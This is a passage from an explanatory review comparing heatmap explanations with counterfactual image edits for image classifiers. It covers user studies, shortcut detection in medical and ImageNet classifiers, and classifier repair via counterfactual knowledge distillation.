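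A verified flip can come from an edit that changes much more than its label suggests. In edits on a classifier of freight and passenger railway carriages, a direction labelled "tracks" had 40 verified flips. In many of the pictures, the generator had turned the whole scene into a view straight down a railway line, often with no carriage left, and the classifier labelled the empty track a freight car. This is a strange and useful discovery about the classifier, but it doesn't test whether adding rails beneath a passenger carriage changes the classifier's label to freight car.

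### What a verified flip proves

A visible, clean and verified edit shows that the change was enough to alter the decision on this image with the rest of the picture unchanged, but not that the feature normally drives the decision.

Suppose a classifier assigns a bird to the yellow-billed species if either its beak or its eye ring is yellow. In one photograph a leaf hides the eye, so blackening the beak flips the decision. In most photographs both yellow marks are visible, and blackening the beak changes nothing. The flip correctly explains the decision for the first bird but would be a poor description of the rest. The unchanged decisions could just as easily mislead a reader into thinking that the classifier ignores the beak.

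The study by Kelly and colleagues includes a similar case, a brain scan with a tumour that the classifier missed. Altering a small patch of pixels was enough to make the classifier report a tumour. The edit shows what would have changed the result, but it doesn't explain why the classifier missed the real tumour.

A claim about what normally drives a classifier's decisions needs evidence from many representative images. It also matters how often the feature occurs in real photographs and whether removing it there changes the score. Bender and colleagues report some of this evidence for the railway carriages. Editing pictures along the tracks direction could flip the classifier's decisions, but among real photographs with tracks, it mislabelled only 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars.

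## What people learn from heatmaps and from edited images

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusion from it, or none. Researchers have tested what people conclude by showing participants heatmaps or edited images and asking them questions. The results depend heavily on the questions asked and on what the comparison group saw.

### Naming the attribute that changed

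Kazimi and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, StylEx and their own method, DiffEx, in an online study with 35 participants. For each of eight bird attributes, participants saw an original photograph, an edited version and a third picture showing the explanation. They then chose which of four attributes best described the feature highlighted in the third picture. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

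| Attribute | Grad-CAM | StylEx | DiffEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feather texture | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| Crest presence | 36% | 68% | 88% |
| Eye colour | 47% | 74% | 82% |
| Beak shape | 50% | 85% | 91% |
| Throat colour | 56% | 79% | 88% |
| Head colour | 59% | 91% | 97% |
| Beak colour | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Upperparts colour | 76% | 65% | 88% |
| Average | 53% | 76.5% | 88.4% |

Grad-CAM scored not far above guessing on feather texture, as expected for a texture that covers the whole body. Its low score on the crest is more surprising, since a bright patch on a crest should be easy to name. It beat StylEx on upperparts colour, but each percentage is consistent with about 34 answers, so its lead is roughly four people.

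The comparison between DiffEx and the other two methods isn't fair. DiffEx's participants saw the edited picture with the name of the attribute, so they could have answered by matching the name to one of the four options without looking at the bird. Oddly, about one answer in nine was still wrong. StylEx's participants saw the edit without a name, so the name alone could account for the 12-point difference between the two methods. This study therefore can't show that DiffEx's edits are clearer.

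The 23.5-point gap between StylEx and Grad-CAM is more relevant to the choice between edits and heatmaps, but the task didn't suit heatmaps. The correct answer in this study was always the attribute that the editor had changed, and Grad-CAM doesn't identify differences between two pictures. In one example from Kazimi and colleagues, the editor had changed the shape of the beak, and the heatmap highlighted both the beak and the wing. They consider this unclear, but the classifier may well have used both.

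Grad-CAM's scores also roughly follow how much the classifier responded to each attribute. Upperparts colour, where Grad-CAM did best, had one of the two highest influence scores in DiffEx's ranking, and the crest and feather texture had the lowest. Across the eight attributes, the rank correlation between the influence scores and Grad-CAM's percentages is about 0.8. Eight attributes are too few to be sure of the pattern, and upperparts colour may have scored well partly because upperparts are large and easy to see. Still, if the classifier hardly used feather texture, a faithful heatmap shouldn't have drawn attention to it, and the participants who failed to name it may have read the map correctly.

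Grad-CAM's participants could have ignored the heatmap and compared the first two pictures, but many evidently didn't, perhaps because the question asked about the third picture.

The study measured how well people could read each display, not whether they learned what the classifier used. An edit to an attribute the classifier ignored would have scored just as well if people could see it. StylEx's identification study has the same limitation.

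### Predicting the classifier's decision

A harder task is to predict what the classifier will decide. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) used this task to compare edited chest X-rays with two kinds of heatmap. Their classifier distinguished healthy lungs from lungs with pneumonia with 91.7% accuracy. To make the edits, they trained a GAN that translates images of one class into the other, and added a loss that penalises edited images the classifier doesn't assign to the new class. The edits flipped 94.7% of the classifier's decisions, compared with 37.8% for the same GAN without the added loss.

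The heatmaps came from LIME and LRP. LIME changes parts of the image, fits a simple model to the resulting scores and highlights the segments that matter most in that model. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) starts from the class score and divides it among the network's units, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Each of the 118 participants, few of whom had experience in health care, worked with only one of the three methods. They used a slider to blend each of 12 X-rays with its explanation, then predicted the classifier's decision. The classifier was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the right diagnosis was not enough to predict its decisions.

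Participants who saw edits predicted the classifier's decisions much better than those who saw heatmaps, by 1.47 standard deviations compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with edits did better than about 93% of the people with LRP heatmaps. The edits also made participants more satisfied, and more confident in their correct predictions but not in their wrong ones. People who saw edits trusted the classifier more, felt less angry and felt more relaxed than the LRP group, but these three differences were not significant compared with LIME. The LIME group therefore trusted the classifier about as much as the group with edits but understood it much less well, which is a good reason not to judge an explanation by the trust it produces.

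However, participants saw the explanation of the very image whose classification they had to predict, and an edit always moves the image away from the classifier's original decision. If the edited lungs look clearer than the original, the classifier must have decided on pneumonia. A heatmap doesn't reveal the decision this way, because clear and cloudy patches occur in the same parts of the lung. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) describe the general problem, which they call leakage, in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. If a heatmap always marked the upper half of the picture when the classifier detected a bird and the lower half when it didn't, anyone could use the map to predict the classifier's decisions perfectly without learning how it recognises birds.

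A second task in GANterfactual is less open to this objection. After the 12 predictions, participants described in their own words what the classifier paid attention to. The researchers gave points for mentioning cloudiness or clearness, and the group that saw edits scored 0.85 standard deviations higher than the LRP group and 0.66 higher than the LIME group. People who had seen heatmaps often named places instead, such as the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. One would expect this difference, since a heatmap marks where the relevant features are, while an edit shows what they look like.

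But the scoring assumed that the classifier used cloudiness, because the images were labeled for it. If the classifier had also learned a shortcut outside the lungs, the people who named the armpits would have been partly right but received no points. The study also had no group without explanations, so although it shows that edits were better than these heatmaps, it doesn't show that the heatmaps were useless. Mertes and colleagues expect edits to have the largest advantage where texture matters more than the position of objects. They deliberately made the edits strong to suit non-experts, and think experts might find them exaggerated. Kelly and colleagues, whose medical edits copy pixel values from other scans, have left testing with clinicians to future work.

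Researchers can easily avoid leakage by showing explanations only for example images and then asking about new ones. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) did this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using LRP heatmaps and 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 new photographs, participants looked at 12 similar examples with the classifier's decisions, then predicted whether the classifier would detect a cat or a horse in the new one. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the examples.

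Participants were right 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without them. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045), and both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants did well when the classifier had correctly detected an animal (79.4%) but worse than chance when it had missed one (36.7%). They expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%.

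The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the classifier was sensitive to. With heatmaps, 83.9% of these were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears, legs or the animal's outline, compared with 54.6% without. People without heatmaps mentioned colour and background more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to give too little weight to properties such as contrast and lighting. So a heatmap may leave out such properties and also make people less likely to think of them.

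Im and colleagues tested 43 people with machine-learning experience on two tasks that a developer might face. In one, participants chose which of two networks was more likely to be right about whether an image showed a train or a bus. One network had learned from correct labels, and the other from a set in which cars, vans and trucks replaced trains and buses. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's decision. A counterfactual image answers a similar question, but here participants had to work from a heatmap.

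The researchers tested Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, a method based on pixel gradients. They also used simple rules to draw an artificial "oracle" map, designed to reveal the answer as far as a heatmap could. Some participants saw the maps only on practice examples, while others also saw them on the test questions.

| Maps shown | Choosing the better network | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
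| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| Grad-CAM, practice only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Grad-CAM, practice and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, practice and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Oracle, practice only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Oracle, practice and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group with maps differed significantly from the group without them after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about six people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of ten points, as Im and colleagues partly acknowledge. The oracle map's failure is more interesting. People interpreted the map in many different ways even though it followed simple rules, so making heatmaps more faithful may not be enough to make them useful.

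The participants' written descriptions gave mixed results. Of those who saw oracle maps, 41.7% noticed that one of the networks responded to cars, compared with 16.7% of those who saw no maps. In the blurring task, however, 83.3% of the people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative decision, but only 12.5% of those with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad did. The groups are tiny, but people who study individual maps may overlook simple patterns in the outputs.

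*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three heatmap methods with a larger sample of 166 graduates in information technology. Participants looked at three photographs of one class with their heatmaps, estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, and predicted whether it would classify each of six further photographs correctly. With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18.1 percentage points on average. The average error was 2.2 points larger with Guided Backpropagation and 3.2 points larger with LIME, and both differences were significant. Participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps also predicted wrongly for 37% of the further photographs, compared with about 40% for LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods.

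This supports Grad-CAM over the other two methods, but the gains are small, and this study also had no group without heatmaps. A person who gave the same sensible estimate for every class might have done about as well.

Guided Backpropagation had the best results on four of the study's seven automatic measures, including the deletion test, where its area was 0.069 compared with 0.127 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). But people estimated the network's accuracy better with Grad-CAM. Automatic tests can show whether a heatmap marks pixels that matter to the classifier, but they are poor predictors of which heatmap will help people.

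### Finding planted features

To test whether people learn which attributes a classifier uses, researchers have to know the answer themselves. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) therefore used pictures of two invented animals built from blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. They also correlated colour and block shape with species in the training images, so that a classifier could learn to use them. Background colour and posture were unrelated to species. Because a program drew the images, Sixt and colleagues could change one attribute at a time and measure how the classifier responded.

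The edits in this study came from an invertible network, a classifier whose layers can also run backwards. The program moves an image's features straight across the decision boundary and then runs the network in reverse to produce the edited image. Because it uses no separate generator, it avoids one of the main objections to counterfactual images, which is that the generator can distort the edit.

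Another group saw *concept explanations*, rows of example images in which highlighted regions mark something the network responds to. A third group saw only a grid of 50 ordinary images, sorted by the classifier's outputs into five columns from "very certain" for one species to "very certain" for the other. All participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. Of the 240 people who took part, 192 gave usable answers.

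| Attribute | Decisions flipped by changing it | Correct with example grid | Correct with edits | Correct with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 3.5–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
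| Average | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the edits did not do significantly better than the grid of ordinary images, but they did help people identify leg position and colour as relevant. The relevance of colour was hard to spot in the grid because both species came in all colours, and many participants reasoned that a relevant attribute had to separate the species perfectly. An edit makes a weak tendency visible by showing the colour shift in the same animal.

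The edits did worse on the background. Measurements with a separate network confirmed that they changed its colour, but only slightly, by 0.045 on a scale where the leg position changed by 0.662. Of the people who saw edits, 21 mentioned this change, and 12 of them wrongly concluded that the background was relevant. Only one other person got the background wrong. So the side changes described in the previous section mislead some viewers even when they are very small.

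These participants had some justification, though, because changing the background flipped 2.6% of decisions, not much less than the 3.9% for block shape. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but participants could hardly have seen that from the pictures.

The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to its importance. The edits changed the block shape more than the colour (0.624 against 0.440 on the same kind of scale), although the colour had the larger effect on the classifier. This happened because the edits moved straight across the decision boundary. The mismatch did little harm here because participants only had to say which attributes mattered, not how much.

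The people who saw concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. One of them said the difficulty was that the animal was highlighted and the background wasn't, so "it could be because of color, shape or rotation." Grad-CAM also highlights regions, so it would probably have the same difficulty, but Sixt and colleagues didn't test it. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34), so highlighting may work better than these results suggest.

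### Heatmaps, edits and plain examples

Ordinary images have also done well in comparisons with heatmaps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), asked 320 people to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw the three training images of the predicted class most similar to the photograph. Another group saw a heatmap that marked the most eye-catching object and was computed without the classifier.

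The photographs came either from all of ImageNet or from its 120 dog breeds. Telling the breeds apart is a fine-grained problem, much like telling the two cuckoos apart. A third of the photographs contained adversarial changes.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
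| Heatmap made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM did about as well as the heatmap that ignored the classifier. The similar images probably helped because people could compare them with the photograph. If the classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the three real lorikeets plainly looked different from the bird in the photograph. A heatmap usually marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong.

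No explanation improved people's accuracy on the dog breeds in this mixed set, and both Extremal Perturbation and the similar images significantly reduced it. The heatmaps marked a broad region of the dog without identifying a distinguishing feature, and the similar images often showed a breed that a layperson couldn't tell from the correct one. Adversarial photographs account for part of this result. When Nguyen and colleagues counted only natural photographs, and weighted them by how often such cases occur, people with similar images judged 82.9% of the dogs correctly. Accepting the classifier's label whenever its confidence passed a threshold was right 81.1% of the time, which is slightly worse than people with similar images but better than people with heatmaps.

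On natural ImageNet photographs, heatmaps did help. The rule was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. In a small follow-up with 11 machine-learning researchers, which combined natural and adversarial images, accuracy was again higher with the similar images (76.7%) than with Grad-CAM (68.0%).

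Checking a label is a different task from learning how a classifier works. A heatmap could correctly show that a classifier relies on a dog's ears and still not help someone check the label if they don't know what that breed's ears should look like. Most of the other tasks also have answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong, but participants can often reach them without knowing which attribute the classifier uses. They can read DiffEx's label, see whether an edited lung has become clearer, or recognise the animal themselves. Of these studies, only the one by Sixt and colleagues asked people which attributes mattered and checked their answers against each attribute's measured effect.

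Several newer studies also use tasks that don't require this knowledge. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named the object in a masked picture shown beside its heatmap. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people judged heatmaps without knowing which text prompts had produced them. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a heatmap gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) let 24 people try interactive explanations of a bird classifier, including edits they could choose. The explanations were mock-ups, which suit a study of how people use such a tool but can't show whether real edits would inform them correctly.

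Plain examples did as well as the edits on the invented animals and better than Grad-CAM on ImageNet. But neither DiffEx's study nor GANterfactual's included a group that saw only examples with the classifier's outputs, so we don't know how much of the edits' advantage over heatmaps they would keep over plain examples. Sixt and colleagues estimate that comparing one explanation method with their image grid would cost about £1,400, so cost is not much of a reason to leave such a group out.

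## Using heatmaps and edits to find shortcuts

A classifier that relies on a shortcut often passes its tests, because the test images come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, using images in which the brightness of the background predicted the answer 98% of the time. The classifier was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set, where the background was no help. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals.)

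Developers can build a balanced test set only if they already know what the shortcut is. An explanation is most useful when they don't.

### Watermarks and shortcuts without a place of their own

In another experiment, Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities. Every photograph had a watermark in the lower right corner, and it was usually bolder if the person was smiling. Heatmaps made with LRP, which divides the class score among the pixels, clearly marked the watermark. For some smiling faces, they barely marked the mouth. For one serious face with a bold watermark, the map showed the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against it.

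Counterfactual images revealed the same shortcut. In one edit from "not smiling" to "smiling", the mouth stayed the same and the watermark became more opaque. Every photograph had a watermark and only its opacity mattered, which the heatmap doesn't show. That omission matters little here, because a developer who sees a bright patch on a watermark already knows that something is wrong and could crop the corner without knowing about the opacity.

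Other shortcuts are features of the object itself. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries. Biologists distinguish "primordial" from "growing" follicles by the layers of cells inside them. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, and in this collection 776 of the 931 primordial follicles were small while 459 of the 576 growing ones were large, so a classifier could do quite well using only size. A heatmap would mark the follicle whether the classifier used its size or its inner cells, but the edits changed the follicle's size and left the inner cells alone. Bender and colleagues write that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to size, position, colour and the absence of a feature.

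### Five classifiers of skin lesions

The most detailed audit of this kind, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two were consumer smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier; ModelDerm, an early version of a classifier later approved in Europe; and SIIM-ISIC, which was modeled on the winner of a 2020 competition.

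For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator on ordinary photographs and another on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. They trained each generator together with its classifier, as in StylEx. From one photograph, the generator produced two edited versions, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, instead of with the photograph, helps exclude changes that the generator makes to every picture. The researchers also modified the training so that the generator would alter an attribute only when the change moved the classifier's score in the intended direction.

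Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in their own words. The table lists some of the features they named.

| Feature | Where it lies | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment | Lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermatoscope images |
| Irregular network of pigment | Lesion | More malignant for three classifiers on dermatoscope images |
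| More colours | Lesion | Usually more malignant |
| Brown spots | Surrounding skin | Differs between classifiers |
| Hair | Surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes more malignant on ordinary photographs |
| Darker skin | Surrounding skin | More malignant on ordinary photographs |
| Pinker tint | Often the whole image | Differs between classifiers |

Dermatologists also use the first three features. The others are not established signs of melanoma. Brown spots can indicate sun exposure and hair can indicate where the lesion is on the body, but a pink tint probably just comes from the lighting or the camera.

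The researchers could also test the tint without a generator. They used a formula to shift the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images and ran the classifiers again. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the edits had suggested. This answers the objection that a generator might have produced the effect, but only for tint. No comparable formula can add an irregular pigment network and leave everything else unchanged.

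The test also shows why how often a feature appears in the edits is a poor measure of its influence. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of its pairs, but shifting the colours changed DeepDerm's output the most. Frequency depends on the classifier, but also on how easily the generator draws a feature and how easily a person sees it.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that heatmaps are poorly suited to such classifiers. Pigment, colours and networks all lie on the lesion, so one bright patch could mean any of them, and a tint has no location. They "surmise" that heatmaps would have missed most of the features they found. This is an informed guess, since their audit didn't ask dermatologists to interpret heatmaps under the same conditions. It is consistent with what Grad-CAM's formula discards, but it probably goes too far for hair and brown spots,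 because a bright patch on the skin beside a lesion would give a dermatologist good reason to look closer.

The effect of skin tone is harder to identify with either heatmaps or edits. In many pairs, the malignant version had darker skin around the lesion, most often for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The darker skin could represent a different skin tone, a shadow or a shorter exposure. DeGrave and colleagues say that their edits cannot separate these because the generator may mix them. Heatmaps can't either, because all three affect the same pixels. Photographs of the same skin under different lighting would help separate them. Even a classifier that responds only to exposure could give different results for patients with dark and light skin, because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

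Before the comparisons, the researchers removed edits that had not produced the intended output and edits in which dermatologists saw visual artefacts. The audit therefore describes how the classifiers responded to changes that a generator could draw well and a dermatologist could name. It could have missed patterns that affect a classifier's output but mean nothing to a dermatologist.

### Why a feature found by an edit is a hypothesis

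In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2024), Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical prediction tasks that used eye photographs, retinal photographs or chest X-rays. A panel of experts from several fields reviewed the attributes StylEx found and treated them as hypotheses. Some were familiar signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart. But eye make-up was associated with a prediction of low haemoglobin, and underexposed X-rays with a prediction of abnormality.

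An edit can show that adding make-up changes the classifier's score, but not why make-up and low haemoglobin occur together in the photographs. The link might come from who wears make-up, from who attends a particular clinic, or from chance. An attribute that looks like a new medical discovery calls for the same caution, because a classifier learns useful signs and accidents of data collection in the same way. To tell them apart, researchers need information about the patients that the edited images don't contain.

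### Adding one disease to a chest X-ray

Some chest X-ray classifiers detect many diseases at once, and one disease can become a shortcut for another because sick people often have several. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RoentMod* by editing X-rays. Their program takes a real scan and adds a finding described in words, such as a lung mass. It combines a chest X-ray generator with a general image-editing method and needs no further training.

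Two radiology readers judged 400 edited scans each. They rated 93% as realistic. For six of the eight requested findings, 89% to 99% of the edits contained the finding. The researchers dropped the other two findings, emphysema and lung nodules. The readers saw no unedited scans for comparison, so the realism figure may be too high.

Cooke and colleagues then took scans without any abnormality, made six versions of each with one finding added, and ran four existing classifiers on them. A classifier that recognised each disease by its own signs should raise only the score for the added finding, but all four also changed their scores for other diseases. Ark+, a model trained on several large collections, relied on such shortcuts the least, yet adding a lung mass raised its scores for every finding tested by 20 to 58 percentile points.

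Part of this rise may be correct. When the researchers asked for fluid in the lungs, the edited scan also showed an enlarged heart in 92% of cases, and for the other findings it did so in 35% to 50%. A classifier that raises its score for an enlarged heart on such a scan may be detecting one that is there. Because an entangled edit like this can make a classifier look worse than it is, Cooke and colleagues had to compare the scores with what the readers found as well as with what they had asked the program to draw.

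Comparing the pneumonia scores of the two scans directly measures how much the new lung mass raised the score. A heatmap for pneumonia could correctly mark the mass but would not measure its effect on the score, so it would add little to this test.

The researchers also trained a classifier on real and edited scans together. On two collections, its AUC was 3% to 19% higher than that of a similar classifier trained only on real scans. AUC measures how reliably a classifier scores diseased scans above healthy ones. In external tests, AUC improved for five of the six findings. The classifier largely stopped using one disease as a sign of another, but it tended to underestimate a disease when a second was present. Each edited scan had only one added finding, so the training replaced one false pattern with a weaker, opposite one.

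A patient's position can also be a shortcut, since very sick people often have their X-rays taken lying down. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) edit the camera view, along with age, sex and fluid around the lungs. Their method, RadCF, adapts a generator trained on one collection of X-rays to a smaller or different one. Changing the view alters the shape of the whole chest, so an edit to one region can't produce that change, and a heatmap has no single place to mark.

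Separate classifiers checked the edits. After a change of view, they recognised the requested view in 99.6% of the images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%. For fluid around the lungs, however, they agreed with the original label only 72.6% of the time. The checking classifier may have made errors, since other editing methods scored between 70.6% and 76.2%, or the edits may have altered the fluid. In an audit, if a classifier's score for fluid changes after an edit of the view, the cause could therefore be the new view or a change to the fluid itself. Xing and colleagues report that their edits helped to detect and reduce a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

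### Repair as a test of an explanation

An explanation that reveals a real shortcut should help someone remove it. In a 2025 study, Bender and colleagues do this with edited images, using a procedure called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). It would work as follows for a cuckoo classifier that relies on leaves.

1. Edit a photograph of a yellow-billed cuckoo until the classifier calls it black-billed.
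2. Ask a *teacher*, such as an ornithologist, whether the bird itself has changed species.
3. If the edit changed the bird's beak and eye ring, discard the picture, because the classifier responded to the right thing.
4. If it only replaced the leaves with twigs, add the picture to the training set with its original label, "yellow-billed".
5. Train the classifier further on the enlarged set.

The added pictures show yellow-billed cuckoos among twigs, where they rarely appeared in the original photographs, so the leaves now predict the species less reliably. The teacher needs to know about birds but doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance.

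Bad explanations should fail this test. A faint adversarial pattern may flip the decision, but training on it teaches the classifier nothing about leaves. The final measurement also uses real photographs, so a pattern that fools several networks can't improve the result as it can improve a flip rate.

Ordinary accuracy would hide most of the improvement. Suppose a blond-hair classifier is right on 98% of blond women and non-blond men, but on only 40% of blond men and 60% of non-blond women. If each of the last two groups makes up 1% of the test set and each of the first two 49%, its accuracy is 97%. The *average group accuracy* (AGA) gives all four groups equal weight and comes to 74%. *Gain* is the share of the remaining error that the repair removes:

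$$\text{Gain}=\frac{\text{AGA}_{\text{after}}-\text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}{100-\text{AGA}_{\text{before}}}\times 100.$$

In the 2025 study, CFKD with edits from SCE raised the average group accuracy of a blond-hair classifier from 72.7% to 79.1%. The Gain, which is the share of the original error removed, is 6.4/27.3, or 23.4%.

Bender and colleagues used Gain as the main measure in their 2026 benchmark. DiDAE, their method of moving along one dictionary direction at a time, had the highest Gain on faces and tissue images, but SCE did better on the synthetic squares.

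| Method | Square | CelebA | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiDAE | 77.0 | 35.5 | 35.0 |
| SCE | 90.6 | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| DiME | 69.1 | 16.0 | −3.9 |
| FastDiME | 66.3 | 13.1 | 15.3 |
| DAE | 0.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 |

On CelebA, SCE produced many more usable flips than DiDAE but repaired the classifier less. This supports the suspicion that some of its flips came from masks and textures that mean nothing to a person. DAE had nearly as many usable flips as DiDAE but a Gain of only 5.0, probably because each of its edits changed hair and sex together.

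The CelebA result is weaker evidence for DiDAE than the gap suggests. SCE's 23.4 comes from a single run, while DiDAE's 35.5 is an average of four runs with a spread of 2.3. More importantly, the researchers had fitted DiDAE's two directions for the faces to the labels for blond hair and sex, so they had already identified the shortcut before the search began, and SCE didn't have this help. DiDAE also had the higher Gain on Camelyon17, where it used a dictionary made without labels, but its results varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE again had only one run.

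A method can also reach a high Gain when few of its edits are good. On the squares, DiME produced a usable flip for only 8% of the images but still reached a Gain of 69.1. A few usable edits may be enough to repair a classifier that relies on a simple shortcut.

The repair also depends on the teacher. In most of these experiments, the teacher was another classifier trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer would rarely have. When people replaced that classifier and gave one verdict for each direction, DiDAE's Gain on CelebA fell from 32.7 to 20.9 in a single run. In the 2025 study, a teacher that accepted and rejected edits at random reduced the square classifier to chance accuracy, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the repair.

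### Freight cars and rail tracks

In most repair experiments, the researchers planted or strengthened the shortcut themselves. In one case, however, Bender and colleagues searched for an unknown shortcut in a classifier trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs of freight cars and passenger cars. They used DiDAE with the public CLIP dictionary, which was not fitted to this classifier. They ranked the dictionary's directions by verified flips, which are edits that changed both the classifier's real decision and the intended coefficient.

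Only four directions had any effect. The first, automatically labeled "bin", changed the body of the carriage, which is a legitimate way to tell the two classes apart. The second changed the rail tracks, which was a new finding. The third changed graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported as a shortcut for freight cars, so finding it again is some evidence that the ranking works.

The paper's first author compared each original picture with its edited version and judged which directions were spurious. After one round of CFKD on the tracks direction, the average accuracy over the four groups (each class with and without tracks) rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6.

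That is a small change in a classifier that made few mistakes. The real photographs with tracks included only 28 freight cars. If the average uses the same photographs, classifying one more of those freight cars correctly would raise it by 0.9 points, more than the whole improvement. The case shows that edits can reveal a feature nobody suspected, but it is weak evidence that the repair made the classifier better. Also, nobody without a stake in the method judged the directions.

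The result for the classifier of fireboats and lifeboats is more convincing, although the researchers had deliberately introduced the shortcut. After the repair, accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on pictures without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on pictures with one. This fits a classifier that had relied on the jet, since repairing it should help mainly where the jet is missing or misleading.

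### Repair with heatmaps compared with repair with edits

Heatmaps can also help people correct a classifier. SpRAy, a method from 2019, makes a heatmap for every training image and clusters similar ones. If the heatmaps in one cluster mark the watermark and those in another mark the mouth, a person can label the images accordingly. Other methods then use these labels to correct the classifier, for example by giving the rare groups more weight or by making the network less sensitive to the direction that represents the watermark.

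Delzer and Bender compared four such corrections with CFKD. All the classifiers were trained on small datasets. Each dataset except the follicle one had 800 training images, and a rare group, such as smiling people with a faint watermark, had only eight. Some datasets had two rare groups and others had one. The table gives average group accuracy. For the heatmap-based corrections, it shows the best of the four in each case, which slightly favours heatmaps.

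| Task and shortcut | Before repair | Best with heatmap labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square brightness, background (two rare groups) | 51.1% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Square brightness, background (one rare group) | 68.1% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling, watermark (two rare groups) | 51.3% | 64.6% | 79.6% |
| Tumour, hospital's staining colour (one rare group) | 75.4% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| Follicle stage, size | 72.5% | 78.3% | 83.9% |

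CFKD did better in four of the five cases and had no effect on the tumour classifier. A bigger problem with the heatmap method, which the table leaves out, is that SpRAy produced no usable labels for four of the nine classifiers, including both versions of the blond-hair classifier. The blond-hair classifier's shortcut was the person's sex, which shows in the hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and make-up, but the heatmaps often formed clusters by background colour instead. In one set of tissue images, the clusters picked out a black bar across a few pictures.

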